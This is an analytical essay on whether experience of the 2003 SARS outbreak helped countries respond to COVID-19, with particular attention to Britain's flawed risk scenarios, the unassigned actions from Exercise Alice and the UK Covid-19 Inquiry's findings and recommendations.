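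Trust was a better explanation. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world would have had 40% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted each other at least as much as people in Denmark do, and 13% fewer if they had trusted their governments as much as Danes do. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference. Some of the surveys date from 2020 and 2021, so people may have trusted their governments more because those governments were handling the pandemic well. Hong Kong also fits poorly, since it kept infections low even though very few people there trusted the government.

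Trust in government does not seem to explain the link between SARS experience and fewer deaths, at least in Chang and colleagues' data. The link became stronger when they added trust in government and the number of tests to their analysis, although they also had to drop eight countries for lack of data.

Age explained nearly half of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died, which ranged from about one in 2,000 in Singapore to one in 60 in Portugal. But Japan has the oldest population in the world and still had few deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also considered whether some populations had partial immunity from related viruses. They used the number of local bat species that carry such viruses as a rough indicator and found no significant association.

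In their results, Taiwan and Vietnam both prevented infections well, but a high share of those infected died. If SARS did help the two countries, they probably learned from it how to stop a virus from spreading, which would not have improved a patient's chances in hospital.

These factors leave about 60% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. The timing of decisions, luck, and things that are hard to measure, such as culture, could account for much of the rest. Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of SARS from East Asia's other circumstances, because there are only six struck places and five of them are in the same part of the world. The sixth is Canada, so its record deserves a closer look.

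### Canada

After the SARS outbreak, Canada's National Advisory Committee on SARS and Public Health recommended reforms that led the government to create the Public Health Agency of Canada. In terms of the six steps of transfer, Canada had recorded the lesson and given it an owner.

Canada then failed to maintain its public health capacity. An article in Policy Options, which draws on a review by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that public health budgets and resources stopped growing or shrank in the years after SARS. Asian governments, by contrast, kept the money and staff they had added and promoted experts who remembered the outbreak. Taiwan's plans require that the response system not lapse in years without a pandemic.

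Canada began imposing controls in March 2020, nearly two months after its first case. By then South Korea was testing widely enough to find new cases, while Canada could only confirm cases doctors already suspected. Canadian officials at first discouraged the public from wearing masks to save supplies for others, whereas Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea rationed masks so that everyone could have some. Canada also enforced quarantine loosely in the early months. Its rules eventually became as strict as those of the most successful countries, but by then the virus had spread across the country.

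The article suggests that Canadians were more relaxed partly because SARS had stayed mostly inside hospitals. That can't be the whole explanation, because SARS also spread mainly through hospitals in Singapore and Taiwan. Neglect in the years after SARS seems more important. Asian governments also had more reason to stay alert because they faced further outbreaks after 2003.

Canada's late start seems to conflict with the results of Ru and colleagues, who count it among the countries that responded strongly. Both could be true if Canada did little while it had few cases and then moved fast as they multiplied. But containment depends on acting in the early weeks. Canada still fared better than the United States and Britain in the first years of the pandemic. Its experience of SARS may have contributed to that, but a comparison of three countries cannot establish it.

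### Spared countries that did well

Several countries that never had a SARS outbreak had few early COVID-19 deaths. By the end of 2020, New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths and Australia 909, or about 5 and 37 per million people. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that placed Norway among the world's best performers. Japan had no SARS cases and less experience of epidemics than most of its neighbours.

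They succeeded in different ways. New Zealand locked down early, while Japan avoided large-scale lockdowns and protected its older people well. The table compares these countries with the places SARS hit, using reported figures for 2020.

| | Low early losses | Middling or high early losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Struck by SARS** | Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam, mainland China | Canada |
| **Spared by SARS** | Japan, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, South Korea (struck by MERS in 2015) | United Kingdom, United States, France, Italy, Spain |

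Five of the six places struck by SARS did well and many spared countries did not, but the two countries that best separate exposure from region are evidence against exposure as the explanation. Canada, outside Asia, had an outbreak and a middling result, while Japan did well without an outbreak. Region alone is not a satisfying explanation either, because South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015 and did well five years later.

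New Zealand and Norway may have succeeded because their governments watched China and Italy in early 2020 and acted within weeks, so their success does not show that either had learned from SARS. That would still be vicarious learning, but it is quicker and easier than keeping up defences for 17 years because of an outbreak elsewhere.

Exposure to SARS probably made people pay attention sooner and governments readier to act. But countries could do well without that exposure, and in Canada it was not enough.

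## How a contained outbreak entered Western plans as a small one

Officials in the spared countries knew that SARS had killed 774 people worldwide, far fewer than influenza kills in an ordinary winter. Anyone ranking threats by death toll would have put SARS near the bottom.

The toll of SARS was low because health workers in the affected places had stopped the outbreak. A spared country could expect a similar toll only if it could also contain an outbreak. Officials who treated the low toll as a property of the disease made their mistake at the second step of transfer, the judgement of relevance. They accepted that another SARS might come but expected it to stay small. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the COVID-19 inquiry obtained the government's internal risk assessments.

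### What the death toll left out

Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts*, estimated how many people each patient infected in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. They worked only from the dates on which patients fell ill, without knowing who had infected whom. But they knew the usual gap between one person's first symptoms and those of the people he or she infected, which averaged 8.4 days in Singapore. From this they calculated how likely each patient was to be the source of each later case:

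pᵢⱼ = w(tᵢ − tⱼ) / Σₖ w(tᵢ − tₖ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that patient j infected patient i, t is the day a person fell ill, and w measures how common a given gap is between the days two such patients fell ill. The sum covers everyone who could have infected patient i. Adding pᵢⱼ over later cases gives the number of people patient j probably infected.

Before WHO's first global alert on 12 March 2003, each SARS patient infected an average of about three other people. Afterwards, the average was about 0.7. It fell from 3.6 to 0.7 in Hong Kong, from 3.1 to 0.7 in Singapore and from 2.4 to 0.3 in Vietnam. In Canada, where Toronto's hospitals relaxed their precautions too early, it fell only from 2.7 to 1.0.

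The difference between 3 and 0.7 new infections per patient compounds quickly. If an outbreak starts with 100 patients and each case infects three others, the next five generations bring 300, 900, 2,700, 8,100 and 24,300 new cases, with the fifth arriving about six weeks after the start. If each case infects 0.7 others on average, the numbers are 70, 49, 34, 24 and 17.

Both outbreaks involve the same virus. In the first, 36,400 people have caught the disease by the fifth generation and the total is still growing fast, while in the second the total never passes about 333. SARS killed roughly one in ten of its known patients, so the first outbreak would already mean about 3,500 deaths and the second would end with about 30.

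Health workers had little room for error. They cut the average number of people each SARS patient infected from 3 to 0.7, which meant preventing about 77% of infections. Wallinga and Teunis call this "barely sufficient". The same reduction would not have stopped a disease in which each patient infected more than 4.3 others without control measures. In their simulations, starting control measures a week later made an outbreak 2.6 times as large on average.

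Chance also affected how large an outbreak became. Wallinga and Teunis simulated 10,000 outbreaks with the same underlying characteristics. The average outbreak had 685 cases, but 95% of them had between 27 and 2,446. They therefore warn against taking a small outbreak as proof of good control, and for the same reason a small outbreak does not prove that the threat was minor.

The 77% figure assumes that control measures caused the whole fall. The return of SARS in Toronto and the evidence from mainland China both suggest that they caused most of it. De Vlas, Feng and colleagues found in *The impact of public health control measures during the SARS epidemic* that each patient infected fewer than one other person on average as soon as the authorities had full control of the response. Many of the measures that most disrupted public life came later, when the outbreak was already dying down.

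The review *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* likewise credits isolation, quarantine and hospital precautions, and finds little evidence that screening arriving travellers detected cases. Glasser, Hupert and colleagues suggest in *Modeling and public health emergency responses* that even disease modellers may have contributed to a "lingering misunderstanding" of how the outbreak ended.

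### Britain's two scenarios

The British government planned for each major risk by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario, a single bad but plausible version of it. It had two such scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an emerging infectious disease, for which officials used data from SARS. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, gives the 2019 figures:

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
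|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths per 100 people ill | 2.5 | 10 |
| Effect of countermeasures | left out | contact tracing assumed to control the outbreak |

The figures had changed little. In 2014 one scenario assumed 750,000 deaths and the other 200. In 2016 the first still assumed 750,000, and the second assumed between 101 and 1,000.

The emerging disease in this table is four times as deadly as influenza to those who catch it. The table shows it killing far fewer people only because officials assumed that contact tracing would keep the number of infections far lower. The table therefore compares an influenza pandemic before any response with an outbreak of the emerging disease after a successful one, much like comparing the 24,300 cases in the worked example with the 17.

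In February 2013 the experts on the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised the health department that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The department still based its scenario solely on SARS. Hallett calls this a significant error because it implied to everyone who used the assessments that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

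The two scenarios led to very different preparations. For influenza, Britain relied on a 2011 Department of Health strategy, which assumed that stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, either where it began or when it reached Britain. Britain planned for half the population to have symptoms and for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The government would encourage people who felt well to carry on with their normal lives.

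Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, told MPs that when planning for flu, "you don't bother to test" (Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Britain therefore had no system of testing and tracing ready to expand.

The health service did prepare to isolate patients with SARS-like diseases and trace their contacts, but on a tiny scale. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, NHS England set up a programme for especially dangerous infections and commissioned four new centres for those that spread through the air, each routinely providing two beds.

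This left no plan for a disease that could spread worldwide but that a country could still contain, provided it could test, trace and quarantine people in very large numbers. COVID-19 was such a disease in 2020, at least for Taiwan and New Zealand. Hallett says it fell between the two scenarios, and that she received no adequate explanation for the gap.

Part of the answer is that officials expected the influenza plan to work for other pandemics too, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". This was reasonable when planning for a pandemic's effects, since any respiratory pandemic fills hospitals and makes staff ill. But the measures a government can use to stop the spread depend much more on the virus.

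Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop the spread. He had been responsible for the 2011 strategy for about 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited, but he is probably right. An influenza plan with thousands of contact tracers would have been useful against a coronavirus, whereas a coronavirus plan that treated mass infection as inevitable would not have helped much. Chris Whitty, who succeeded Davies, only half agreed, because he thought a country also needs a plan for when containment fails.

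### The missing SARS plan

Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly included an assurance that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, based partly on lessons from the 2003 outbreak. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, the government produced no national plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease, and the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

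She did receive two interim plans from public health agencies. The Health Protection Agency wrote the first in December 2003 to coordinate its own response, for use alongside SARS plans from the health departments and the NHS. Its successor, Public Health England, wrote the second for MERS in 2014 and marked it as an internal document. Nobody seems to have set out how the whole country would handle quarantine, contact tracing or border controls in such an outbreak.

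A national plan may have existed in 2003 and then been lost, even though the government failed to produce one 20 years later. Whether it had existed made little difference by 2019, because officials could not have used a plan they could not find. The assurance probably did harm, since an official who wondered whether 200 deaths was too low an estimate could read in the same assessments that the department was already prepared for SARS.

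### The turn to influenza

Davies told the MPs that experts and policymakers in the United States and Europe, as well as Britain, had a "bias to flu".

Western planners had good reasons to focus on influenza at first. Soon after SARS ended, a strain of bird flu called H5N1 spread through poultry in much of Asia and killed about half of the people known to have caught it. It rarely passed from person to person, but scientists feared that it could begin to spread more easily. In November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, most of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs.

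Western governments were therefore willing to spend large sums because of a disease on the other side of the world. But they already knew influenza, which had killed about 228,000 people in Britain in the pandemic of 1918 to 1920 and tens of thousands more in the pandemic that began in 1968. They could also prepare for it by buying vaccines and antivirals, which would be of little use against a new disease that had no vaccine or antiviral of its own. Singapore prepared for influenza too, but it kept the contact tracing it had used against SARS.

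The next pandemic was indeed influenza. H1N1, or swine flu, spread around the world in 2009 and was mild for most people. Britain officially recorded 457 deaths and never needed many of its stockpiled vaccines and masks. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government, judged it "proportionate and effective". She also warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, and that officials might mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction.

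Hallett concludes that the 2009 swine flu pandemic gave Britain's governments a false sense of security. It killed few people mainly because the virus was mild, but officials became more confident in their plans. They had made the opposite mistake with SARS, attributing its low death toll to the disease itself rather than to the enormous effort to contain it.

International assessments added to the confidence. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, ranked the United States first, Britain second and South Korea ninth. Bollyky and colleagues later found no meaningful association between such scores and infection rates. Hallett objects that nobody asked what Britain was prepared for. She writes that the only possible answer was that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy, which was mainly a way to manage the casualties.

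### Whether Britain could have known better

The planners have a serious defence. Influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett accepts this too. Preparation also costs money, and a false alarm can do more damage than the outbreak it warns of.

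Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, told the MPs that every pandemic virus is new in some way and that choosing which one to prepare for is extremely difficult. He also thought Britain had been unlucky. Genetic studies suggest that travellers brought the virus into the country at least 1,300 times, which would have strained any tracing system. Planners who studied SARS could easily have concluded that a disease that spread widely before symptoms appeared could not be controlled. Glasser and colleagues found it hard to imagine isolating infected people efficiently before they had symptoms.

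Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, said her unit did not have enough staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. Several witnesses and government departments went further and described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

Hallett rejects that description. She argues that after SARS and MERS a pandemic-scale coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, and that leaving it out of the risk assessments was a fundamental error. Whitworth agreed that such an outbreak had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. This is consistent with his view that nobody could have expected full preparation, because Britain could have done much more and still fallen well short of that.

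Several of the warnings were written down well before the pandemic, though they were easier for an inquiry to spot after more than 225,000 deaths. WHO put SARS and MERS on its 2017 list of diseases that urgently needed research, and the next year it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet identified. Walport wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the national risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies, but less consistently to prevent them. He made similar points to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014.

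The government's own rules also allowed officials to consider a coronavirus pandemic. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded a risk as too unlikely only if it had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Two dangerous new coronaviruses had infected people in the ten years to 2012, so it is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of a pandemic that low. Hallett's table of past pandemics lists a coronavirus as a possible cause of the "Russian flu" that began in 1889 and killed about 132,000 people in Britain.

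The people involved disagree about what they believed at the time. Davies told the MPs that Britain's infectious disease experts "really did not believe" that another SARS would reach the country, and she called this a form of British exceptionalism. In Civil Service World's *UK was not as prepared for Covid as it could have been*, people who had worked with her replied that they and Davies had agreed to prepare for all health threats, including coronaviruses. The health department pointed to years of preparation for diseases such as SARS and MERS.

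The risk assessments fit neither account very well. Officials planned for a SARS-like disease reaching Britain, so they cannot all have thought it impossible. But they planned for an outbreak that would make only about 2,000 people ill.

Hammond's point about staff is a good argument against planning for everything, but a weaker one against adding a single scenario. Officials could have asked what would happen in the SARS scenario if contact tracing failed at first. This would have shown how many tracers, tests and quarantine places the country lacked, though ministers would still have had to pay for them. Even Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal for a large MERS outbreak, stopped at 50 confirmed cases.

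## Lessons written down but not carried out

SARS did lead to some changes in the countries it spared, mainly in how governments warn each other. In 2005 WHO's member states agreed a new version of the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report any outbreak that might become an international emergency, even if the disease is new. The European Union opened the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control the same year. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) reports that British officials still relied on both in 2016, when they rehearsed for a MERS outbreak and discussed whom they would have to alert.

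A treaty binds each new government, and an agency has its own staff and budget, so neither depends on people who remember SARS. But these reforms mainly helped with disclosure, the first step of transfer. Each country still had to find and pay for its own contact tracers, laboratories and isolation rooms.

The evidence of how lessons went unused is clearest in Britain, because few other countries have held a public inquiry with the legal power to obtain internal documents. British officials had recorded most of the lessons of SARS by 2005 and several of the lessons of MERS by 2016, but they failed at the next two steps, which were to assign the lessons to an owner and to maintain them.

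### Britain's first rehearsals

Britain began rehearsing for SARS before the outbreak was over, with Exercise Shipshape, which covered England and Wales, on 6 June 2003. Hallett lists warnings from the exercise about contact tracing and quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, care homes, the division of work between departments, and the need for a national plan. Britain had trouble with nearly all of these in 2020.

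Northern Ireland held its own exercise that December and concluded that officials needed to talk more about preventing the first spread of a virus, not only about coping with its effects. A year later, a Scottish exercise found that there were too many separate plans for infectious diseases.

Specialists gave similar advice. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at England's Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote in 2003 that nobody should assume SARS would stay away or that a second outbreak would be controllable. He wanted local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against "quick fixes" whenever a new threat appeared. The Health Protection Agency, reviewing its experience of SARS, noted that tracing and isolation had worked elsewhere and found that the public health service had few staff to spare for a long outbreak.

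### Exercise Alice

By early 2016 Sally Davies, the chief medical officer, was worried about how England would handle a large outbreak of MERS, and the health department commissioned a rehearsal. On 15 February, 43 people met in London for the one-day exercise, most of them from the department, NHS England and Public Health England. Chris Whitty, who later succeeded Davies, was among them.

The exercise used an invented outbreak in two parts. In the first, sixty people come home from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia feeling well. Ten days later, three of them go to three different hospitals, where emergency departments are already full of patients with flu-like symptoms. Two of the three have recently attended a large gathering at a London mosque. Doctors suspect MERS once they learn where the patients have travelled, and within two days a laboratory confirms two of the cases. In the second part,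 there are 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

The participants had many questions about South Korea's outbreak the year before, including whether any of the roughly 17,000 people quarantined there had infected others and whether screening travellers had helped. They could not say whether checking temperatures at British ports was feasible.

Quarantine caused the most disagreement. Most participants understood "quarantine" as compulsory and "self-isolation" as voluntary, but some used the terms interchangeably. They discussed holding people in hotels, as South Korea had done, but were unsure that the law allowed it. As a practical step, they suggested asking people to stay at home, with a leaflet and daily contact from health protection staff. They also could not settle whether to treat high-risk contacts without symptoms as if they were infected.

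These were good questions to ask nearly four years before COVID-19. The participants turned them into 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and a plan comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The official report lists all 12 in a table, but the "Action allocation" column is empty.

All 21 participants who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. In one sense it had, because it showed them gaps in their knowledge. But Hallett found that the health department, which was responsible for assigning each action to someone, never did so.

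### What became of the twelve actions

Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the inquiry that some actions were partly completed. The Korean briefing paper and the quarantine plan were among those left unfinished. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over Public Health England's work on infectious diseases in 2021, has given a fuller defence. Its reply to an information request, published by the inquiry as the UK Health Security Agency's *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), goes through the list:

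| Action | The agency's answer in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Briefing paper on the Korean outbreak | Port screening is of "minimal use"; details of individual cases unavailable, except for the first patient; British protocols worked in 2018 |
| Plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation | Background research used in guidance; compulsion outside Public Health England's remit |
| Blood-test procedure that laboratories could scale up | Used for a case in 2018; scaling up well rehearsed in other outbreaks |
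| Plan for taking samples in the community | Guidance published; processing to be adjusted to the size of the outbreak |
| System for collecting data from contacts | Existing systems suitable for any disease |
| Summary of Ebola lessons, definition of a high-risk contact, answers to contacts' questions | Included in procedures or published guidance |
| Video on protective equipment, protocol for drug trials, rules for rationing treatment, ways to reach NHS staff | Outside Public Health England's remit |

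Part of this defence is sound. Research on SARS also found little evidence that screening arriving travellers detected cases, so a paper recommending fever checks at Heathrow might have done more harm than good. The agency had working protocols too, and health workers successfully managed a case of MERS that a traveller brought to Britain in August 2018.

But the Alice participants had asked about much more than ports. South Korea's experience of quarantining thousands of people was relevant whether or not airport screening worked, and officials could have studied it without the details of each patient. A single imported case also tests only the first hours of the Alice scenario, and Britain had already shown in 2003 that it could handle a few such cases.

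Quarantine is the clearest example of why it mattered that nobody was responsible for carrying out the actions. Public Health England could research quarantine but could not decide whether to enforce it. The health department could have taken up that question, and had set up a project on how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it then paused the project in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". In September 2016 the department's board recognised that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would raise significant problems, but the project was still on hold in 2020.

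The claim about laboratories looks weak too. Public Health England acknowledged in January 2017 that it might run short of testing capacity in a pandemic, and thought it was unlikely to use private laboratories, which South Korea had used during MERS. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that the agency took no steps before COVID-19 to prepare for a surge in testing.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, returned to this failure. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that British scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but the country had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months. Hallett names Singapore, Australia and Germany as better prepared. SARS had spared Australia and Germany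 too, so the lack of a SARS outbreak does not excuse Britain.

Finishing the 12 actions would not have given Britain a testing system. Exercise Alice dealt with MERS, which spreads mainly in hospitals, and writing a briefing paper would not have provided any contact tracers. But someone writing a serious quarantine plan would have had to ask who would pay for the hotels, what the law permitted, and how many people the country could isolate. The health department concluded in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

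### Eight beds

NHS England did take responsibility for one set of lessons. In March 2015, English hospitals rehearsed for Ebola and were confident they could treat one patient, but much less confident about treating several at once. Soon afterwards, NHS England created its programme for especially dangerous infections, with its eight beds for airborne diseases, partly because of the continuing threat from MERS and SARS.

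Hallett counts the programme as a notable success, though only for a small outbreak. It lasted because NHS England had a defined task and money to carry it out, but the task covered only small numbers of patients. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases of such a disease, and neither body was responsible for preparing for thousands.

### A board that stopped meeting

Assigning someone to do the work was not enough either. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, and concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. This time the government put a body in charge of the work, setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. The Cabinet Office and the health department led it jointly, with a work plan and a deadline of early 2018.

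By August 2017, Katharine Hammond of the Cabinet Office was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work. The committee of ministers that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because he believed it had the resources to do the job.

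In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus had still not been fully carried out. The board had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but much of the planning for hospitals and social care was unfinished.

Ministers and officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. It took staff away from pandemic work across the United Kingdom. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that it also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Yellowhammer also left the country with larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of its supply chains.

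Both effects were probably real, but the board had missed its original deadline before its year without meetings, and Hallett concludes that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. She also notes that the Cabinet Office had shifted resources to deal with at least 32 emergencies since 2009. With emergencies that frequent, a preparation programme that stops for each one is unlikely to finish.

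### The United States and France

Other spared countries also let preparations lapse. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body in the United States, published a report on the lessons of SARS, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidance in case the disease returned. But more than a decade after SARS disappeared, researchers in Texas who had developed a possible vaccine could not find the money to test it in people.

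The United States and France had built up large stocks of masks for an influenza pandemic. The American government handed out many of its masks in 2009 and did not fully replace them, while France let its stock shrink during the 2010s. Masks expire and warehouses cost money, so a stock lasts only if the government decides every few years to keep paying for it. Canada similarly neglected its public health capacity.

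### Why the work stopped

Limited funding was part of the reason. From 2009 to January 2020, Britain's main public funder of health research committed about £3.8 million to studies that scientists could design in advance and start as soon as a pandemic began. That was roughly £380,000 a year, out of annual spending of more than £1 billion. Small sums are easy to postpone because nobody notices the missing research until an outbreak.

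There was also little public pressure. SARS killed nobody in Britain, so no bereaved families were asking what had happened to the contact tracers. South Korea's legislators investigated after MERS, but Britain's parliament had no comparable reason to ask about Exercise Alice. The inquiry that eventually uncovered the exercise's history followed the Covid-19 pandemic, and groups of bereaved people took part in it.

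Secrecy made outside pressure even less likely. No councils took part in Exercise Alice, and the Local Government Association, which represents them, did not learn of it until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the inquiry that local planning would have been different if councils had known how important quarantine might be. Councils also had contact-tracing expertise that the government failed to use early in the pandemic. The association obtained the report on Exercise Cygnus only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

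Staff and ministers also changed jobs often, and the system relied heavily on what individuals remembered. During Cygnus, participants drew on their memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic instead of consulting the plans. That pandemic had been mild, so their memories were a poor guide to a severe one.

Claas Kirchhelle, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses, blamed "selective official memory capture" for the failure to act on warnings. Hallett adds that officials had come to treat holding an exercise and writing a report as the end of the job. The same problems with testing, tracing, isolation and borders came up repeatedly between 2003 and 2016, and each exercise presented them as new findings.

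### The inquiry's remedies

Hallett's recommendations address these causes. She wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any emergency exercise, governments should publish a report within three months and, within six, an action plan that states who will do what. An online archive should keep the reports and plans available when staff move on. Each government should report to its legislature at least every three years on the risks it has identified, what it has done about them, and what it has left undone.

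She also recommends "red teams", groups of outside experts who challenge official plans and help design exercises. Their help matters more if the exercise results are public, since officials who expect newspapers to report their failures may prefer an easier test. An independent statutory body would assess the country's preparedness as a whole.

The government has carried out some of this. Exercise Pegasus, held over three days in September and October 2025, involved thousands of participants and a fictional outbreak of an enterovirus, which usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. According to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), participants had to respond when the disease emerged, try to contain it, and then limit the damage. Cygnus had begun in the seventh week of a pandemic, too late to practise containment.

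A new strategy has replaced the 2011 influenza plan, and the UK government says it is investing around £1 billion in health protection over the current spending period, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). That figure covers health protection in general, so it does not show how much will pay for tracers or laboratories kept ready for a pandemic. The UK government has also promised to track its commitments to the inquiry on a dashboard. The Scottish Government presented its first preparedness report to the Scottish Parliament on 30 September 2025 and plans another every three years, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

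Progress on the independent body has been slower. Hallett wanted an interim version within 12 months of her July 2024 report, but in January 2025 the Scottish Government was still waiting for the UK government to consider the idea further.

Publication is also slow. The third day of Pegasus was 30 October 2025, so Hallett's three-month limit would have required a report by the end of January 2026. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus*, ministers instead promised one for winter 2026, after a final phase on recovery planned for that summer. They can reasonably argue that the exercise was not over until that phase ended, and they used interim findings in the new strategy. But on that timetable, local authorities and other outsiders would wait more than a year for a full account of the weaknesses that Pegasus exposed in the first days of an outbreak.

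## How warnings from Asia were discounted in early 2020

The last of the six steps of transfer is use. When the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia came out of Wuhan, most of the countries that SARS had spared had few contact tracers and no quick way to expand testing. But they had several weeks to watch Asian governments deal with the same virus, and they had much of the information those governments had.

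### From the first reports to lockdown

| 2019–20 | Taiwan and South Korea | United Kingdom | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 31 January | Taiwan checks passengers from Wuhan (31 December) and opens its command centre (20 January); South Korea invites companies to submit tests (28 January) | Scientific advisers meet (22 January); ministers meet (24 January) | Stops flights from China and declares an emergency (31 January) | Announces a ban on most foreigners who have recently been in China (31 January) |
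| 1 to 20 February | South Korea adds private laboratories (7 February) and finds the Daegu outbreak (18 February); Taiwan rations masks | Modellers adopt the influenza worst case for planning (10 February) | Tests mainly people with links to China | Sends laboratories faulty test kits |
| 21 February to 8 March | South Korea's outbreak peaks at about 900 new cases a day, then shrinks | Prime minister chairs his first emergency meeting on the virus (2 March) | Finds local spread (21 February); seals off 11 towns (23 February) | Lets laboratories use their own tests before approval (29 February) |
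| 9 to 23 March | Taiwan closes its border to nearly all foreigners (19 March) | Advises distancing (16 March); orders a lockdown (23 March) | Announces a national lockdown (9 March) | Declares a national emergency (13 March); advises distancing (16 March) |

On 22 January, members of Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) noted that Wuhan could not keep up with testing and almost certainly had many more cases than it had reported (*Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)*, 2020). Two days later, Matt Hancock chaired the first emergency meeting of ministers. Chris Whitty then told the public that the risk to them remained low and that the country was well prepared, according to the Health Foundation's *Government holds first COBR meeting on 2019-nCoV* (2020).

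The risk may well have been low that day, but the assurance about preparedness was wrong. Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh whose emails the inquiry has published, wrote on 25 January that he was very worried (Woolhouse 2024). He hoped the government was preparing seriously behind its calm public manner, but he could see no sign of this in Scotland.

In November 2025, Baroness Hallett published her second report, on how Britain's four governments made their decisions. In her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she called February 2020 "a lost month". The BMA, the British doctors' union, points out that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair an emergency meeting on the virus until 2 March. By then, Italian authorities had known for more than a week that the virus was spreading in Italy.

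Italy and the United States had acted faster than Britain at their borders, restricting travel from China a week before Taiwan barred foreigners who had recently been there. But both were weak at finding cases at home. Italy's testing criteria called for a link to China, and its first local case was found only because a doctor in Codogno tested a man who did not meet them. South Korea had made a similar mistake before its MERS outbreak, when it guarded against infection better at airports than in emergency rooms.

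### The belief that nobody could stop the virus

British advice in early 2020 still followed the 2011 influenza strategy. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Public Health England had therefore advised against large-scale testing or tracing. The agency saw no point in continuing either outside hospitals once the virus was spreading in the community.

On 10 February the government's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O (2020), judged that the worst-case scenario for influenza was appropriate for planning against the new virus. With so little data, this was a defensible way to estimate how many hospital beds the country might need, but the scenario left out containment.

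Britain then had only eight confirmed cases, all infected abroad, according to the minutes of the *Sixth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* the next day. The advisers were already discussing when a British epidemic would peak, and noted that the country could not add COVID-19 to its regular influenza testing before the following winter. South Korea, with a few dozen cases, had brought in private laboratories four days earlier.

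A planning note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), apparently written before Britain had confirmed a case, treated only two scenarios as worth planning for. In one, China brought its outbreak under control, "demonstrating it can be done", and the few cases that reached Britain did not spread. In the other, each patient infected two or three others and perhaps 2% of patients died. It omitted the possibility that China would control its outbreak while Britain failed to control its own, which is roughly what happened in spring 2020.

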